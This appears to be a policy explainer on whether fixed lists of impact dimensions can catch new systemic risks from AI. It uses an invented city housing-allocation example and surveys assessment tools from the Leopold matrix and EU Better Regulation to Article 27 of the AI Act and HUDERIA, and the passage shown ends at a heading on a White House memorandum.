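# Structured impact assessment for AI systems: can a fixed list of dimensions identify new systemic risks?

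## What is a structured impact assessment, and when does a risk count as new?

An impact assessment is a study of the likely effects of a decision. An *ex ante* assessment (Latin for "from before") is one carried out and written down before the decision is made. Governments have long made such assessments for new laws, roads, dams and spending programmes, and some now require them for artificial intelligence (AI) systems.

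An assessment is structured when the assessors work through a standard list of headings instead of deciding each time what to look at. Each heading, such as health, privacy or competition, is a *dimension*. The list is a *fixed list* if the people in charge choose the headings before they know the case and apply the same ones to every case until they formally revise them.

In an invented example, a city with 9,000 households waiting for public housing wants to buy an AI system to rank the applicants. Before the council signs the contract, a housing officer completes the city's standard impact assessment form. The form has five dimensions, and the officer scores each from 0 (no harm expected) to 4 (severe harm expected).

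| Dimension | What the officer finds | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | The system reads medical and income records | 3 |
| Equal treatment | The system learned from past allocations, which favoured some districts | 3 |
| Appeal | Applicants can ask an official to look again, but receive no reasons | 2 |
| Physical safety | No effect expected | 0 |
| Public cost | Modest yearly fee | 1 |

A *scoring tool* is a form that turns answers into points, and points into a level or a ranking. An *aggregation rule* combines the five numbers into one result. If the city adds the points, the system gets 9 out of 20, which the city's bands might label "medium". If the city takes the highest single figure instead, the same answers from the officer give 3 out of 4, which might count as "high".

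### What officials use the form for

Officials use a form like this for three jobs that are easy to confuse. They identify risks by naming the possible harms, rate those harms by likelihood and severity, and decide how much scrutiny the project gets. For example, a file rated "medium" might go to an outside reviewer, while one rated "low" goes straight into the archive.

*Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) treats the first two jobs, identification and analysis, as separate. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, makes much the same distinction and puts impact assessments among the methods for analysing and evaluating risks. It puts taxonomies, which are lists of risk categories with examples, under identification, as a starting point.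 The housing form fits this division fairly well. The officer who fills it in identifies very little, because the people who drafted its five headings did most of the identifying, perhaps years earlier and with other purchases in mind.

Canada's federal government openly uses a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, to set the amount of scrutiny for projects that automate decisions about people. According to Irigoyen and colleagues, the score places a system on one of four levels, and the obligations grow with the level.

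A gap in identification weakens every later step. A harm that fits no heading gets no points, however carefully the officer rates the rest, so it can't raise the level of scrutiny. Sometimes a system will score high on privacy, and the outside reviewer brought in for that reason will notice the unlisted harm. But if a project's only serious harm is unlisted, the project will score low and no outside reviewer will be brought in.

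### Systemic and catastrophic risk

The housing form covers one purchase by one city, but some harms depend on the connections between many such purchases. A *systemic risk* is a risk of large harm that spreads through the links between parts of a system. Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, collect definitions from finance, climate research and other fields. One of the most cited, by Kaufman, contrasts breakdowns in an entire system with breakdowns in its individual parts. Lucas, Renn and Jaeger (2018), in *Systemic Risks*, illustrate the contrast with a car and a sewing machine, either of which can fail completely without creating a systemic risk because no vital service to society fails with it.

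Harm can spread in several ways, most simply along direct links, as when the failure of local banks in the 1930s brought down others that had dealings with them. Feedback makes it worse, because an effect strengthens its own cause. For example, savers who see a queue outside a bank join it, and the longer queue frightens more savers. *The Systemic Risk Perspective* contrasts conventional risks, which stay contained in space and time and follow linear patterns of cause and effect, with systemic risks, in which a system may absorb many small disturbances until one more pushes it past a threshold and it changes abruptly.

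The last route is common dependence, where many parts rely on the same thing. Bengio and colleagues see it in general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and which companies build into many products. Applications in healthcare, finance and education now depend on a small number of these models, so a fault in one model can reach every application that uses it. Models from separate developers may also share weaknesses, since they seem to process information in similar ways.

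Suppose forty cities each buy a housing system, and each system has a 5% chance of a serious failure in a given year. On average, two cities a year will have a failure. If the systems are unrelated, it is practically impossible for all forty to fail in the same year. If all forty cities run the same software and it fails everywhere or nowhere, the average is still two a year, but there is a 5% chance each year that every city fails at once, leaving no neighbour able to lend staff or take over cases. Helbing's definition, which Hacker and colleagues also collect, depends on this difference between independent and interdependent failures. Forty officers completing forty forms would give identical answers in both situations. A question about how many other cities use the same supplier would reveal the problem, but only if it were already on the list.

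A *catastrophic risk* is a risk of harm on a very large scale, whether or not the harm spreads through a system. A dam that bursts above a large town is a catastrophe even if every service outside the valley keeps running. A two-day failure of a card-payment network spreads to shops, pharmacies and transport, but most people would consider it far from catastrophic. In practice, people use the terms more loosely. Hacker and colleagues point out that some AI companies use "catastrophic" in their safety frameworks for risks that others would call systemic, and one definition in their collection counts a serious nuclear accident as a systemic event. The European Union's AI Act defines "systemic risk" more narrowly, as a legal term tied to the most capable general-purpose models.

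### Three senses of "new"

"New risk" can mean different things. *Emerging risk*, a project page of the International Risk Governance Council, defines a risk as emerging if it is new, or if it is familiar but appears in a new or unfamiliar context. To judge whether a fixed list can identify new risks, it helps to distinguish kinds of new risk by what is already on the list.

A risk can be a new instance of a listed harm. For example, if thieves copy the applicants' medical records from the supplier's server, the harm is an ordinary breach of privacy, which the form already lists, even though the software may be only a month old. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on how societies have handled environmental and safety risks, finds that most of the major successes of recent decades came in roughly similar cases. A new engine or factory process may be unlike anything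 before it, but its fuel, fumes and waste follow chemistry that regulators already understand.

A *new pathway* is an unlisted route to a kind of harm that is on the list. The standard historical example is chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. In the 1970s the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland discovered that chlorine from these gases destroys ozone high in the atmosphere. Less ozone lets through more ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer. "Human health" would have been on almost any list of the time, but an assessor who looked under that heading for poisoning would have found little and stopped there. The housing system could also cause a listed harm by an unlisted route. Consultants might work out which phrases in an application raise its rank and sell that knowledge, so that households who cannot pay fall down the queue. Equal treatment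 is on the city's form, but under that heading the officer looks at records of past allocations and might miss this risk.

The risk may also come from old technology. IRGC's *A characterisation of emerging risks* describes established technologies that produce unexpected effects because their surroundings have changed, for instance as infrastructure ages or operators grow overconfident. An organisation that carries out assessments only when it buys something new would miss these effects.

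A *new kind of harm* is one that fits none of the listed dimensions. Suppose that after five years no official in the housing department can judge need without the software, and then the supplier goes out of business. The city has lost a skill, which none of the five headings covers. The closest is public cost, but that only covers money.

Whether a risk counts as a new kind of harm or a new pathway can depend on how the drafters worded the list. In the early 1960s Rachel Carson drew public attention to chemicals that build up in the fat of animals and damage wildlife. That damage would be a new kind of harm on a list with headings only for human health and property, but a new pathway on one with a heading for wildlife. If a drafter wrote a heading broad enough to cover every harm, such as "effects on society", no harm would count as a new kind, but the heading would hardly help an assessor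 find harms.

Whether a fixed list can capture a new risk may therefore depend on the sense of "new". The list can usually capture a new instance of a listed harm, if the officer is honest and competent. Whether it captures a new pathway depends largely on the wording, because a question about the harm itself ("could anyone's health suffer, by whatever route?") can cover pathways that a question about one cause would miss. A new kind of harm fits only in a *catch-all category*, such as "other risks", until someone revises the list. The distinction may matter in practice, since *Social Control of Technological Risks* proposes that newly discovered mechanisms of harm will predict difficulty and delay better than new technologies do.

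### The Collingridge dilemma

Every ex ante assessment faces a difficulty that David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it cheaply but know too little about its harmful effects to say what they should change. By the time those effects are clear, change has become slow and costly. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes his full statement, and Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) quotes a shorter one: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

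Many of a technology's effects cannot be observed early on because they appear only as people adopt it and rearrange their work and habits around it. Control is lost later largely because of what Collingridge called entrenchment. Other technologies and organisations come to depend on the first one, so changing it means changing them too, and those who profit from it resist. In the week before the council signs the housing contract, it can rewrite the terms as it likes. Five years later, the council finally has good evidence of how the system affects applicants, but the welfare office now takes its data from the ranking and the staff who did the work by hand have retired.

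An ex ante assessment always takes place early, when assessors have the most freedom and the least evidence. What they know comes mostly from earlier cases, and a fixed list is one way of storing that knowledge. Genus and Stirling read Collingridge as saying that people who know about a class of similar decisions may be able to avoid big mistakes, even when they know little about the technology in front of them.

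His better-known remedy, which does not rely on foresight, is to prefer choices that are *corrigible*, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and correct it cheaply. Genus and Stirling list some ways to do this: keep several options open, favour many small units over a few large ones, and choose low fixed costs where nobody knows what a correction would cost. For the city, this might mean signing a one-year contract and keeping a few officers who still allocate homes by hand. The council could do all of this without naming any harm. A fixed list can therefore cover more than it first seems to, because a standard question about how long a serious error would go unnoticed, and what switching back would cost, applies to any error. The answer would help the council rate the purchase and decide how closely to watch it, but it would not identify a harm.

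The dilemma is easy to overstate. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (Liebert and Schmidt, 2010) argues that it rests on assumptions about time, knowledge and power that no longer hold so well, and that Collingridge is vague about what "early" and "late" mean. *Social Control of Technological Risks* uses the historical record to challenge the bleakest version of the dilemma. Engineers could never calculate every way a reactor or an airliner might fail, yet civil aviation has become extremely safe and, by the article's account, nuclear power has done far less harm than people in the 1970s feared. Backup systems, the small number of sites, competent operators and the near-absence of opposition to strict control all helped. The article concedes that a few decades may be too short to prove that a rare disaster is under control. It also counts AI among the hard cases, as a loosely bounded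 technology whose risks depend heavily on how people choose to use it.

Bengio and colleagues describe a related present-day problem, which they call the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities grow quickly while evidence about their risks arrives slowly, so policymakers who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. They also warn that acting early can entrench an ineffective measure. This could happen with a fixed list of dimensions.

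### The case for a standard list, and the case against

The simplest argument for a fixed list is that it makes assessments comparable. If two suppliers of housing systems answer the same five questions, the council can compare their answers directly. If each supplier chose its own headings, differences between the files would reflect the choice of headings as much as the systems.

A standard list also makes people accountable. An officer who skips the privacy question leaves a visible gap, and an applicant whose data later leaks can point to what the officer wrote. Publishing the results adds to the pressure, as Irigoyen and colleagues note about Canada. A list written before a project starts is harder to trim to suit that project. By contrast, the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, names broad categories of systemic risk but gives no single definition. Hacker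 and colleagues warn that this gives interested parties more room to influence what counts as a systemic risk.

A more modest argument for a fixed list, and perhaps the strongest, is that it guards against forgetting. Most of the harm a housing system does will probably be of kinds that earlier systems also caused, and a busy officer can overlook even a well-known danger. Considering a heading on the list takes a minute and sometimes prevents a scandal.

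But a list can also preserve a mistake. Genus and Stirling describe what Collingridge called the Kehoe problem, named after the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings became the basis for a wrong limit for safe exposure. Assessors answering the question "is exposure below the limit?" would have given reassuring answers for as long as the limit stood. A row of zeros is similarly misleading because it looks like a finding of safety but means only that the officer expects none of the listed harms. Assessment can also become routine. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that environmental impact assessment and technology assessment have rarely guided decisions as their founders hoped, and have often shifted to easier questions or been reduced to procedure. Headings may also narrow what assessors think of, which experiments could test.

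A missed harm counts against a list only if somebody could have named it at the time and the form gave them no place or reason to do so. In 1960, no assessor would have written that refrigerants destroy ozone, with or without a form, because nobody knew the chemistry.

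## How are fixed lists used to assess laws and large programmes?

The Environmental Policy Act of 1969 required US federal agencies to report on the likely environmental effects of their projects. *A Procedure for Evaluating Environmental Impact* (Leopold, Clarke and colleagues, 1971) quotes a complaint from the journal *Science* that the law's instructions were too vague for agencies to examine those effects usefully, let alone fully, and offers a very large table as an interim remedy. Governments have since built other tools around standard lists, and these differ mostly in what officials do after going through the list.

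### The Leopold matrix

The US Geological Survey published the table as Circular 645, and it became known as the Leopold matrix. Its columns list 100 actions a project might involve, such as building highways, blasting or dumping mine waste. Its rows list 88 characteristics of the environment, including erosion, fish, scenic views and human health. That makes 8,800 cells, each pairing one action with one thing it might affect.

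The assessor fills in only some of the cells. They pick the actions that matter for the project, usually about a dozen, then go down each of those columns and draw a diagonal line through every cell where a significant effect seems likely. In the most important cells, they then write two numbers from 1 to 10. The upper left number is the magnitude of the effect, meaning its scale or extent, and the lower right number is its importance. Leopold and colleagues expected a typical project to need 25 to 50 cells.

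The assessors tried the method on a proposed phosphate mine in Los Padres National Forest in California. The company planned to dig open pits, crush the ore and treat it with acid on the site. California condors, which were rare and endangered, flew over the area. In the cell where "blasting" meets "rare and unique species", the assessors wrote 5 for magnitude, because they expected a moderate effect on the birds, and 10 for importance, because they considered the condor's survival very important. Some of the other cells show how much the two numbers can differ.

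| Action | Characteristic | Magnitude | Importance | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blasting | Rare and unique species | 5 | 10 | Moderate effect on condors, whose survival matters greatly |
| Surface excavation | Camping and hiking | 2 | 4 | Small area, but public land in a populous state |
| Mineral processing | Atmospheric quality | 2 | 3 | Small plant, but sulphurous gases |
| Spills and leaks | Water quality | 1 | 4 | Rare, but moderately serious if they happen |

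Leopold and colleagues wanted to keep facts apart from preferences, so they scored an impact's magnitude and importance separately. Two geologists who disagree about the value of a stream should still be able to agree on how much soil a new bridge will wash into it. In another of their examples, bridges cause heavy bank erosion, which scores 6 or more for magnitude but only 1 or 2 for importance because the streams already carry so much sediment.

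The assessors don't add the numbers up. Leopold and colleagues warn that no two cells in one matrix are strictly comparable, so a 5 for condors and a 5 for scenery can't be treated as equal. Reviewers can compare the same cell across two versions of a project, or use a high number to start a negotiation. For instance, if condors soar only by day, the company might agree to run its trucks at night.

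Crossing two lists also helps assessors find effects, which matters for new pathways. The matrix's 188 headings give 8,800 combinations to consider, some of which are not obvious. In the cell for mineral processing and rare species, the assessors noted that smell and smoke from the plant might keep condors from landing to catch prey. They admitted that nobody knew how the birds would react, but still gave the cell scores of 5 and 10. An assessor with only the heading "rare species" might have considered only the blasting and the trucks.

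The method has limits as a search tool, one of them deliberate. To avoid counting an effect twice, Leopold and colleagues advise assessors to mark only its most direct cause. An assessor would not mark "mineral processing" as a danger to aquatic life, even if its waste is toxic, because the columns for mine waste and spills already cover that effect. As a result, a long chain of effects shows up only if its links happen to have their own columns. The matrix has no cell for a chain that runs through two separate projects, so it is poorly suited to systemic risk. Leopold and colleagues conceded that the table, despite its size, might not contain everything a full analysis needs, and they laid it out so that users could add rows and columns.

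### Points settled in advance

The Battelle environmental evaluation system, from 1972, relied more on arithmetic. According to Ponce's *The Battelle Environmental Evaluation System for Water Resource Planning*, a research team at Battelle Columbus Laboratories developed it for the US Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that builds dams and irrigation works. *The Battelle EES* lists four categories of the environment, divided into 18 components, which are divided in turn into 78 parameters that assessors measure.

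The team also decided how much each parameter counts. It shared out 1,000 "importance units" among the 78, by its own judgement, which comes to about 13 each on average. For every parameter, the assessor converts a measurement into a quality score between 0 (very bad) and 1 (very good), once for the future with the project and once for the future without it. The change in quality times the parameter's units gives the project's effect on that parameter, and the sum over all 78 gives its overall effect:

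Overall effect = Σ (importance units × [quality with project − quality without project])

In an invented example, a parameter for oxygen in the water is worth 30 units, and a dam would lower its quality from 0.8 to 0.5. That would reduce the dam's score by 9 units (30 × 0.3). If better flood control added 12 units elsewhere on the list, the two changes would total +3.

An assessor using the Leopold matrix judges importance afresh for each project, whereas the team that developed the Battelle system made that judgement once for all future projects. This makes assessments more consistent, because two teams with the same measurements must reach the same total, and it lets a planner compare one dam with another. But it also makes the list much harder to change. Anyone can quickly add a row to a Leopold matrix, but adding a 79th parameter to the Battelle system requires taking units away from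 the other 78, after which new totals can't be compared with old ones.

Besides calculating a total, assessors attach a "red flag" to major adverse effects to point out fragile parts of the environment that need closer study. Point systems in general can hide a bad result in the total, and a flag can prevent this. Flags help less with an effect that nobody has measured because no parameter exists for it.

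### How the European Commission screens a proposal

Laws are harder to assess than dams because most of their effects depend on how people respond. The European Commission, which drafts European Union laws, probably has the most elaborate written procedure for assessing them. Its Better Regulation Guidelines set out principles, and its *Better regulation toolbox* gives officials practical instructions. The toolbox lists 69 tools, of which Tool 18 covers identifying impacts.

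The European Commission's *‘Better regulation’ toolbox 2023* (2023) describes that step in detail. Before turning to the list, the official works out who will have to behave differently because of the law, and how. The official then looks for second-round effects, and only after that considers what these changes mean for public goals. In one of the toolbox's examples, a new label lets shoppers compare the energy efficiency of electrical goods, so they buy more efficient ones. The label also costs money, manufacturers pass the cost on, and demand falls. The official has to determine the net effect. Somebody who follows such a chain carefully could find a harm that no heading on the list covers.

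The official then screens the proposal against all 35 headings on the list, including climate, animal welfare, public health, culture, the position of small businesses, financial markets and fundamental rights. The screening covers good and bad effects, direct and indirect, intended and unintended, over the short and long term. A longer table gives questions to consider under each heading.

Some of these questions show how a list comes to include harms that were once unexpected. Under "climate", officials consider whether a proposal affects emissions of ozone-depleting substances such as CFCs. Other questions concern the escape of genetically modified organisms and "hybrid threats", which combine tactics such as cyberattacks and disinformation. The Commission also revises the list from time to time. When it consulted the public on its *Draft Revised Impact Assessment Guidelines*, it asked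 whether the questions in its 2009 guidelines were complete and up to date, and whether it should add or remove any.

The list covers systemic risk only in places. One question under financial markets concerns "direct impacts on macro-economic stability", although systemic harm is often indirect. Under "resilience", officials consider whether a proposal would make the EU more dependent on other countries for critical technologies. If forty cities relied on one housing system from a supplier inside the EU, that question would not reveal their shared dependence. A broader question about the EU's resilience in the relevant policy area might, if the official thought of suppliers. The Commission describes the list as indicative, so officials may go beyond it, but none of its 35 headings is for other impacts.

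Most headings drop out at the next stage, when the official selects the impacts that deserve proper analysis. The toolbox gives several grounds for keeping one:

- it is central to how the law will achieve its purpose;
- it is large in absolute terms;
- it is small overall but heavy for a particular group, such as very small firms or a remote region;
- it bears on another important EU policy;
- stakeholders disagree about it or are likely to raise it.

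The official measures the impacts against a baseline, meaning what would happen without the law, and must justify which ones are selected. Every assessment has to report on small and medium-sized businesses, competitiveness and fundamental rights, or explain why it does not analyse them further. The official then analyses the selected impacts, in numbers where possible. Officials cannot leave out a significant impact because they lack data, and under the toolbox, they should describe in words what they cannot quantify.

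A new risk may well be more likely to be dropped at this selection stage than at the screening. An official can easily defend keeping a compliance cost of €20 million a year. A possible harm of unknown size is harder to defend, and if it is really new, there may be no stakeholders worried about it either. Whether it is kept then depends on an official willing to argue for it, who can cite the toolbox's separate tool on strategic foresight.

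### The Regulatory Scrutiny Board and the changes of 2026

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board reviews the draft assessment before the proposal goes to the Commissioners. The Board is part of the Commission, but its members include outside experts as well as officials, and they judge the assessment independently of the department that wrote it. Their opinion is positive, positive with reservations, or negative. For example, the Board's *Impact assessment / 28th regime*, an opinion on a plan for a single set of EU company rules, opens with a positive verdict and a summary of the policy. It then turns to the key issues, where the Board notes additional information from the justice department. As a sceptical reader outside the drafting team, the Board may notice something missing, though it works mainly from the draft.

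These rules are changing. According to the European Commission's *Better regulation* page, the current guidelines date from November 2021 and the current toolbox from 1 December 2025. The Commission marks the chapter with the list of impacts as updated. A larger reform followed in April 2026 with the Commission's *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026). Officials will now draw up a "matrix of key impacts" at the start of each assessment to decide what to study and how deeply. They will treat major new laws differently from targeted changes to existing ones. The Board will look at more assessments, but for targeted changes it will give recommendations instead of a verdict.

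The Commission will still prepare an assessment for urgent proposals if it can. In the most extreme cases, it may publish a shorter analytical document up to three months after adopting the proposal. That document must define the problem, explain the chosen approach and assess the key impacts, including costs and benefits. A document published after the proposal is hardly *ex ante*, but Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, may still have time to use it.

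The new matrix could matter considerably for unlisted risks, but its content is still unclear. More than 60 civil society organisations and trade unions objected to the reform in an open letter. *Commission reply on Better Regulation offers little reassurance to civil society* (2026), a statement from the European Environmental Bureau (EEB), reports the Commission's answer of August 2026 that the matrix will not be confined to costs and will not be the same for every proposal. The EEB complains that the Commission has not yet explained how the matrix will work in practice, and the guidelines and toolbox were still being revised at that point. A matrix that officials adapt to each proposal could make room for a risk that no standard heading covers, but it could equally fix the scope of the study when officials know least. A commentary on the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2026) criticises the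 reform as a whole, arguing that it lowers the framework's standards to fit what the Commission already does under time pressure.

### Austrian thresholds and American prices

Austria replaces some of this discretion with numerical thresholds. Since 2013 its federal ministries have checked draft laws and large projects against a set of impact dimensions, including public finances, businesses, the environment, consumer protection, children and young people, and equality between women and men. A ministry has to analyse a dimension in depth only if the proposal crosses one of that dimension's materiality thresholds. For financial effects on businesses, for example, ministries have used a threshold of 10,000 affected companies or a total of €2.5 million a year. For several kinds of effect on children, the threshold has been 1,000 young people.

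A threshold is harder to argue away than a general duty to consider significant effects, and it saves ministries from writing long chapters about trivial ones. But it works only where officials can make at least a rough count in advance. A limit of 1,000 children would exclude a measure that severely harmed 900 but include one that mildly inconvenienced 1,100. Thresholds also miss new kinds of harm, because they are set only for dimensions already on the list.

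When US federal agencies write regulations, they use a method that starts from costs and benefits instead of headings. The White House's Office of Management and Budget explains the method in Circular A-4, a guidance document it first issued in 2003 and rewrote in 2023. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the office to revoke the 2023 version and reinstate the 2003 one.

Under Circular A-4, an agency explains why a rule is needed, describes what would happen without it and sets out the main alternatives. It then estimates the effects of each alternative, puts a money value on as many as it can, and discounts future amounts to present value to calculate a net benefit for each option. Because money is the common unit, the agency does not need a fixed set of dimensions and can include any effect that someone identifies.

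The 2003 circular tells analysts to consider "countervailing risks", which are harms that a rule causes as a side effect and that analysts might otherwise miss. Its example is a fuel-economy standard that makes light trucks less safe. The category covers any kind of harm, so it works somewhat like a catch-all, but it narrows the search to the rule's own side effects.

Where an agency cannot estimate a benefit, it can calculate how large the benefit would have to be to justify the rule. If a rule costs $50 million a year and each accident it prevents would do $10 million of damage, the rule breaks even by preventing five accidents a year. Officials can then discuss whether five is plausible, even with poor data. They can do the same for a harm, but somebody has to identify it first. Unlike a closed list, a cost-benefit analysis can in principle include any effect. But it gives analysts fewer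 reminders of what to look for, and effects without a price can easily be described in the text and then given less weight than those in dollars.

### What the evidence on quality measures

Under the European Commission that took office in December 2024, only 18 of 80 legislative proposals came with an impact assessment, according to European Parliament research service figures quoted by the environmental law charity ClientEarth (2026). Another 25 had, or were due to have, a less formal analytical document, and 37 had neither. The content of the assessment list therefore made little difference to what anyone found about most of the proposals.

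The count covers proposals as the Commission submits them. Parliament and the Council often rewrite them afterwards, and the Commission says that Parliament no longer assesses its substantial amendments and that the Council has never done so. Bruegel, an economics think tank in Brussels, also finds that the institutions assess few amendments. An amendment can therefore add a risk to a law after the only structured search for risks has ended. To remedy this, the Commission proposes a common definition of a substantial amendment, a simple calculation of costs and a short template covering costs, benefits, affected groups, competitiveness and innovation. That list would be much shorter than the one for the original proposal.

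Other studies grade the documents themselves. In the best-known American example, *How Well Does the U.S. Government Do Benefit-Cost Analysis?* (2007), Robert Hahn and Patrick Dudley used a long checklist to grade 74 regulatory analyses from the Reagan, Bush and Clinton years. The checklist covered such items as whether the agency had estimated total costs, considered alternatives and reported net benefits. Hahn and Dudley found that more than 70% of the analyses gave no quantitative information on net benefits, and they found no clear improvement over time.

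These findings are useful for judging diligence. An agency that leaves out net benefits has skipped a basic step, and two graders can largely agree that it has. But such a checklist measures only whether certain items are present. If the city in the housing example graded its old assessment forms this way, an officer who filled in all five headings, with evidence for each, would get full marks even if the department later lost the ability to judge need without the software.

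The Regulatory Scrutiny Board exercises more judgement than a checklist allows, because its members can object to an assessment's arguments as well as its gaps. They still examine the assessment before the law takes effect, so a positive opinion can endorse the quality of the analysis but cannot confirm that it was right. The Board's *RSB Annual Report 2023* reviews trends in impact assessments and evaluations, and includes a special feature on how the Board scrutinises competitiveness, which every assessment must already address.

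Assessors' omissions can only be found by reviewing a law's effects after it has been in force for a while. Some researchers have done this for costs. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared forecasts with later results for more than two dozen environmental and workplace safety rules, and found that regulators had tended to overestimate the total cost. This is a fair test of forecasting, but only for an effect that regulators already knew they had to estimate.

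The Commission's evaluations of existing laws could in principle go further. The European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, described the evaluation system in the title of a 2018 report as "well-established" but "incomplete", and Bruegel singles out evaluations as the weaker part of the Commission's work. The Commission tells evaluators to check whether the expected impacts came about, and says that the typology of impacts in Tool 18 is also valid for evaluations. An evaluator who keeps to the same 35 headings may therefore miss the same effect that the original assessor missed. None of these measures of quality involves taking the harms that surprised people and checking whether the assessors had named them.

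## What do impact assessments for AI systems ask?

Organisations were writing impact assessments for AI systems before most laws required them. In *A systematic review of artificial intelligence impact assessments* (2023), Stahl and colleagues reviewed 181 documents and identified 38 assessment methods. They found partial agreement on what an assessment should contain and how to carry it out. *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template with AI Practitioners* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 38 methods dealt mainly with human rights and ethics, and that their templates left gaps on the environment, democracy, safety, human agency and the economy.

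Official bodies have since produced their own instruments, including an international standard, an article of the EU's AI Act, a Council of Europe method and a White House memorandum. Unlike Canada's federal questionnaire, none of these prescribes a total score.

### ISO/IEC 42005

*Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (ISO/IEC 42005, 2025) is voluntary guidance from two international standards organisations, ISO and IEC. It is for organisations of any size or sector that develop, provide or use AI. ISO and IEC recommend assessing a system throughout its life, from design to monitoring after release, and updating the assessment as needed.

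One half of the standard covers the process. An organisation decides when to assess, how broad the assessment should be and who is responsible. It sets thresholds for "sensitive" and "restricted" uses and its own scales of impact. Staff then carry out the assessment, analyse and record the results, get them approved and keep monitoring the system.

In the other half, assessors describe the system, its purpose, its data and models, the places and languages in which it will work, and the people it affects. They record benefits as well as harms, and they consider unintended uses, failures and "reasonably foreseeable misuse". In the housing example, the officer could use the misuse heading to mention consultants who sell phrases that raise an applicant's rank.

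One annex contains a two-page taxonomy of harms and benefits, and another contains an example template of about seven pages. Both annexes are "informative", meaning that organisations don't have to follow them. An organisation can shorten the taxonomy, add to it or write its own, so the list becomes fixed only when the organisation adopts one and keeps using it. This makes the standard easy to adapt to a new kind of harm, but it also means that two companies can follow the guidance and look for different harms and benefits.

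The word "foreseeable" also means that an assessor has no duty to record harms that nobody could reasonably have expected. This is fair to the assessor, but it leaves the most surprising harms out of the assessment.

### Article 27 of the EU AI Act

Article 27 requires some deployers to carry out a *fundamental rights impact assessment*. Deployers are organisations that use an AI system in their work, as opposed to providers, which develop it or put it on the market. The duty applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, in areas such as hiring, credit and public benefits. Cyber Security 360's *DPIA, LIA e FRIA* lists three groups of deployers with this duty: public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess and price life and health insurance.

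A city that ranks applicants for public housing would very probably have to make one. The article sets out six things to describe, which the city might answer like this:

| What the deployer describes | The city's answer |
|---|---|
| The process in which it will use the system | Ranking applications; an officer makes the final offer |
| How long and how often it will use the system | Every working day for three years |
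| The people and groups likely to be affected | 9,000 waiting households, including disabled applicants and recent migrants |
| The specific risks of harm to them | Lower ranks for people from districts that past allocations neglected |
| Human oversight | Two officers check a sample of each week's ranking |
| What it will do if the harm occurs | Return to ranking by hand; a named official handles complaints |

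The six items are fixed, but the fourth leaves the search for harms almost entirely to the deployer. The article provides no list of harms to check, and the deployer has to decide which of the many rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights the system might affect. Because the item covers harm to people by any route, the deployer can easily include a new pathway to harm. The department's loss of its own ability to judge need is harder to include, since no identifiable group suffers from it until the software fails.

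The deployer carries out the assessment before first using the system. In similar cases, it can rely on an earlier assessment or one by the provider, but it must update anything that has changed. It then reports the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act.

The duty was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU amended the Act through a package called the AI Digital Omnibus, and deployers now have until 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* confirms the new date. Mondaq's *The AI Digital Omnibus* reports that Parliament adopted the package on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June.

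That notice, from 16 November 2026, opened a consultation on a draft questionnaire that deployers will have to use once it is final. The draft follows the order of the six items. The Commission's AI Office wrote it with help from the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights and plans to turn it into an online tool. Comments are open until 15 January 2027, and the AI Office also invited deployers to try the draft on one of their own systems.

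Much of the content overlaps with the data protection impact assessment that EU privacy law already requires for risky uses of personal data. The older wording of the article, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27*, stated only that the new assessment should "complement" the privacy one. Under the newer wording in *Article 27 fundamental rights impact assessment for high risk AI systems*, deployers can cross-refer to the privacy assessment or copy in the relevant parts. This saves work, but deployers could also repeat the privacy assessment's omissions. Cyber Security 360 point out that an AI system can threaten people's rights without processing any personal data, and a deployer who starts from the privacy assessment may overlook such a threat.

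Article 27 doesn't require scoring, but others have built rating methods around it. The Catalan data protection authority, APDCAT, offers a free desktop program that rates four risk indicators for each affected right (Rijo, 2026, *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*). The legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero wrote a method for EU-funded researchers in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (2026), a note that is not official EU guidance. Researchers using the method rate likelihood and severity on four levels for each right, without numbers or averaging across rights (Rijo, 2026, *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*).

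### HUDERIA

In November 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, adopted HUDERIA (the human rights, democracy and rule of law impact assessment). It accompanies the Council's treaty on AI, which obliges the countries that join to manage AI risks, but HUDERIA isn't binding and those countries can use other methods. Public bodies or companies can apply it at any point in a system's life, and they should repeat it as circumstances change.

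An assessment has four parts. Assessors first consider the system's context, including what it is for, how its developers built it and where people will use it, to decide whether it needs a closer look. They then work out who might be affected and involve those people in the assessment. Next, they judge each possible harm by its scale (how serious it is), scope (how many people it reaches), reversibility and probability. Finally, they plan how to prevent or reduce the harms and how victims can get a remedy.

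Unlike Article 27, HUDERIA names democracy and the rule of law as things that an AI system can harm in their own right. In the housing example, an assessor could ask whether residents can still hold the council responsible for who gets a home, even if no particular group loses out. The question about reversibility also helps when the assessor can only partly describe a harm. It resembles Collingridge's advice to prefer mistakes that people can correct.

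The 2024 method doesn't include a formula for an overall score. An earlier, more detailed proposal, prepared for the Council by the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute, added points for the gravity of a harm, the number of people affected and the likelihood. The top level of gravity was called "catastrophic", but this was a rating for harm to a listed right or institution, not a separate heading to search under.

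### The White House memorandum M-25-21

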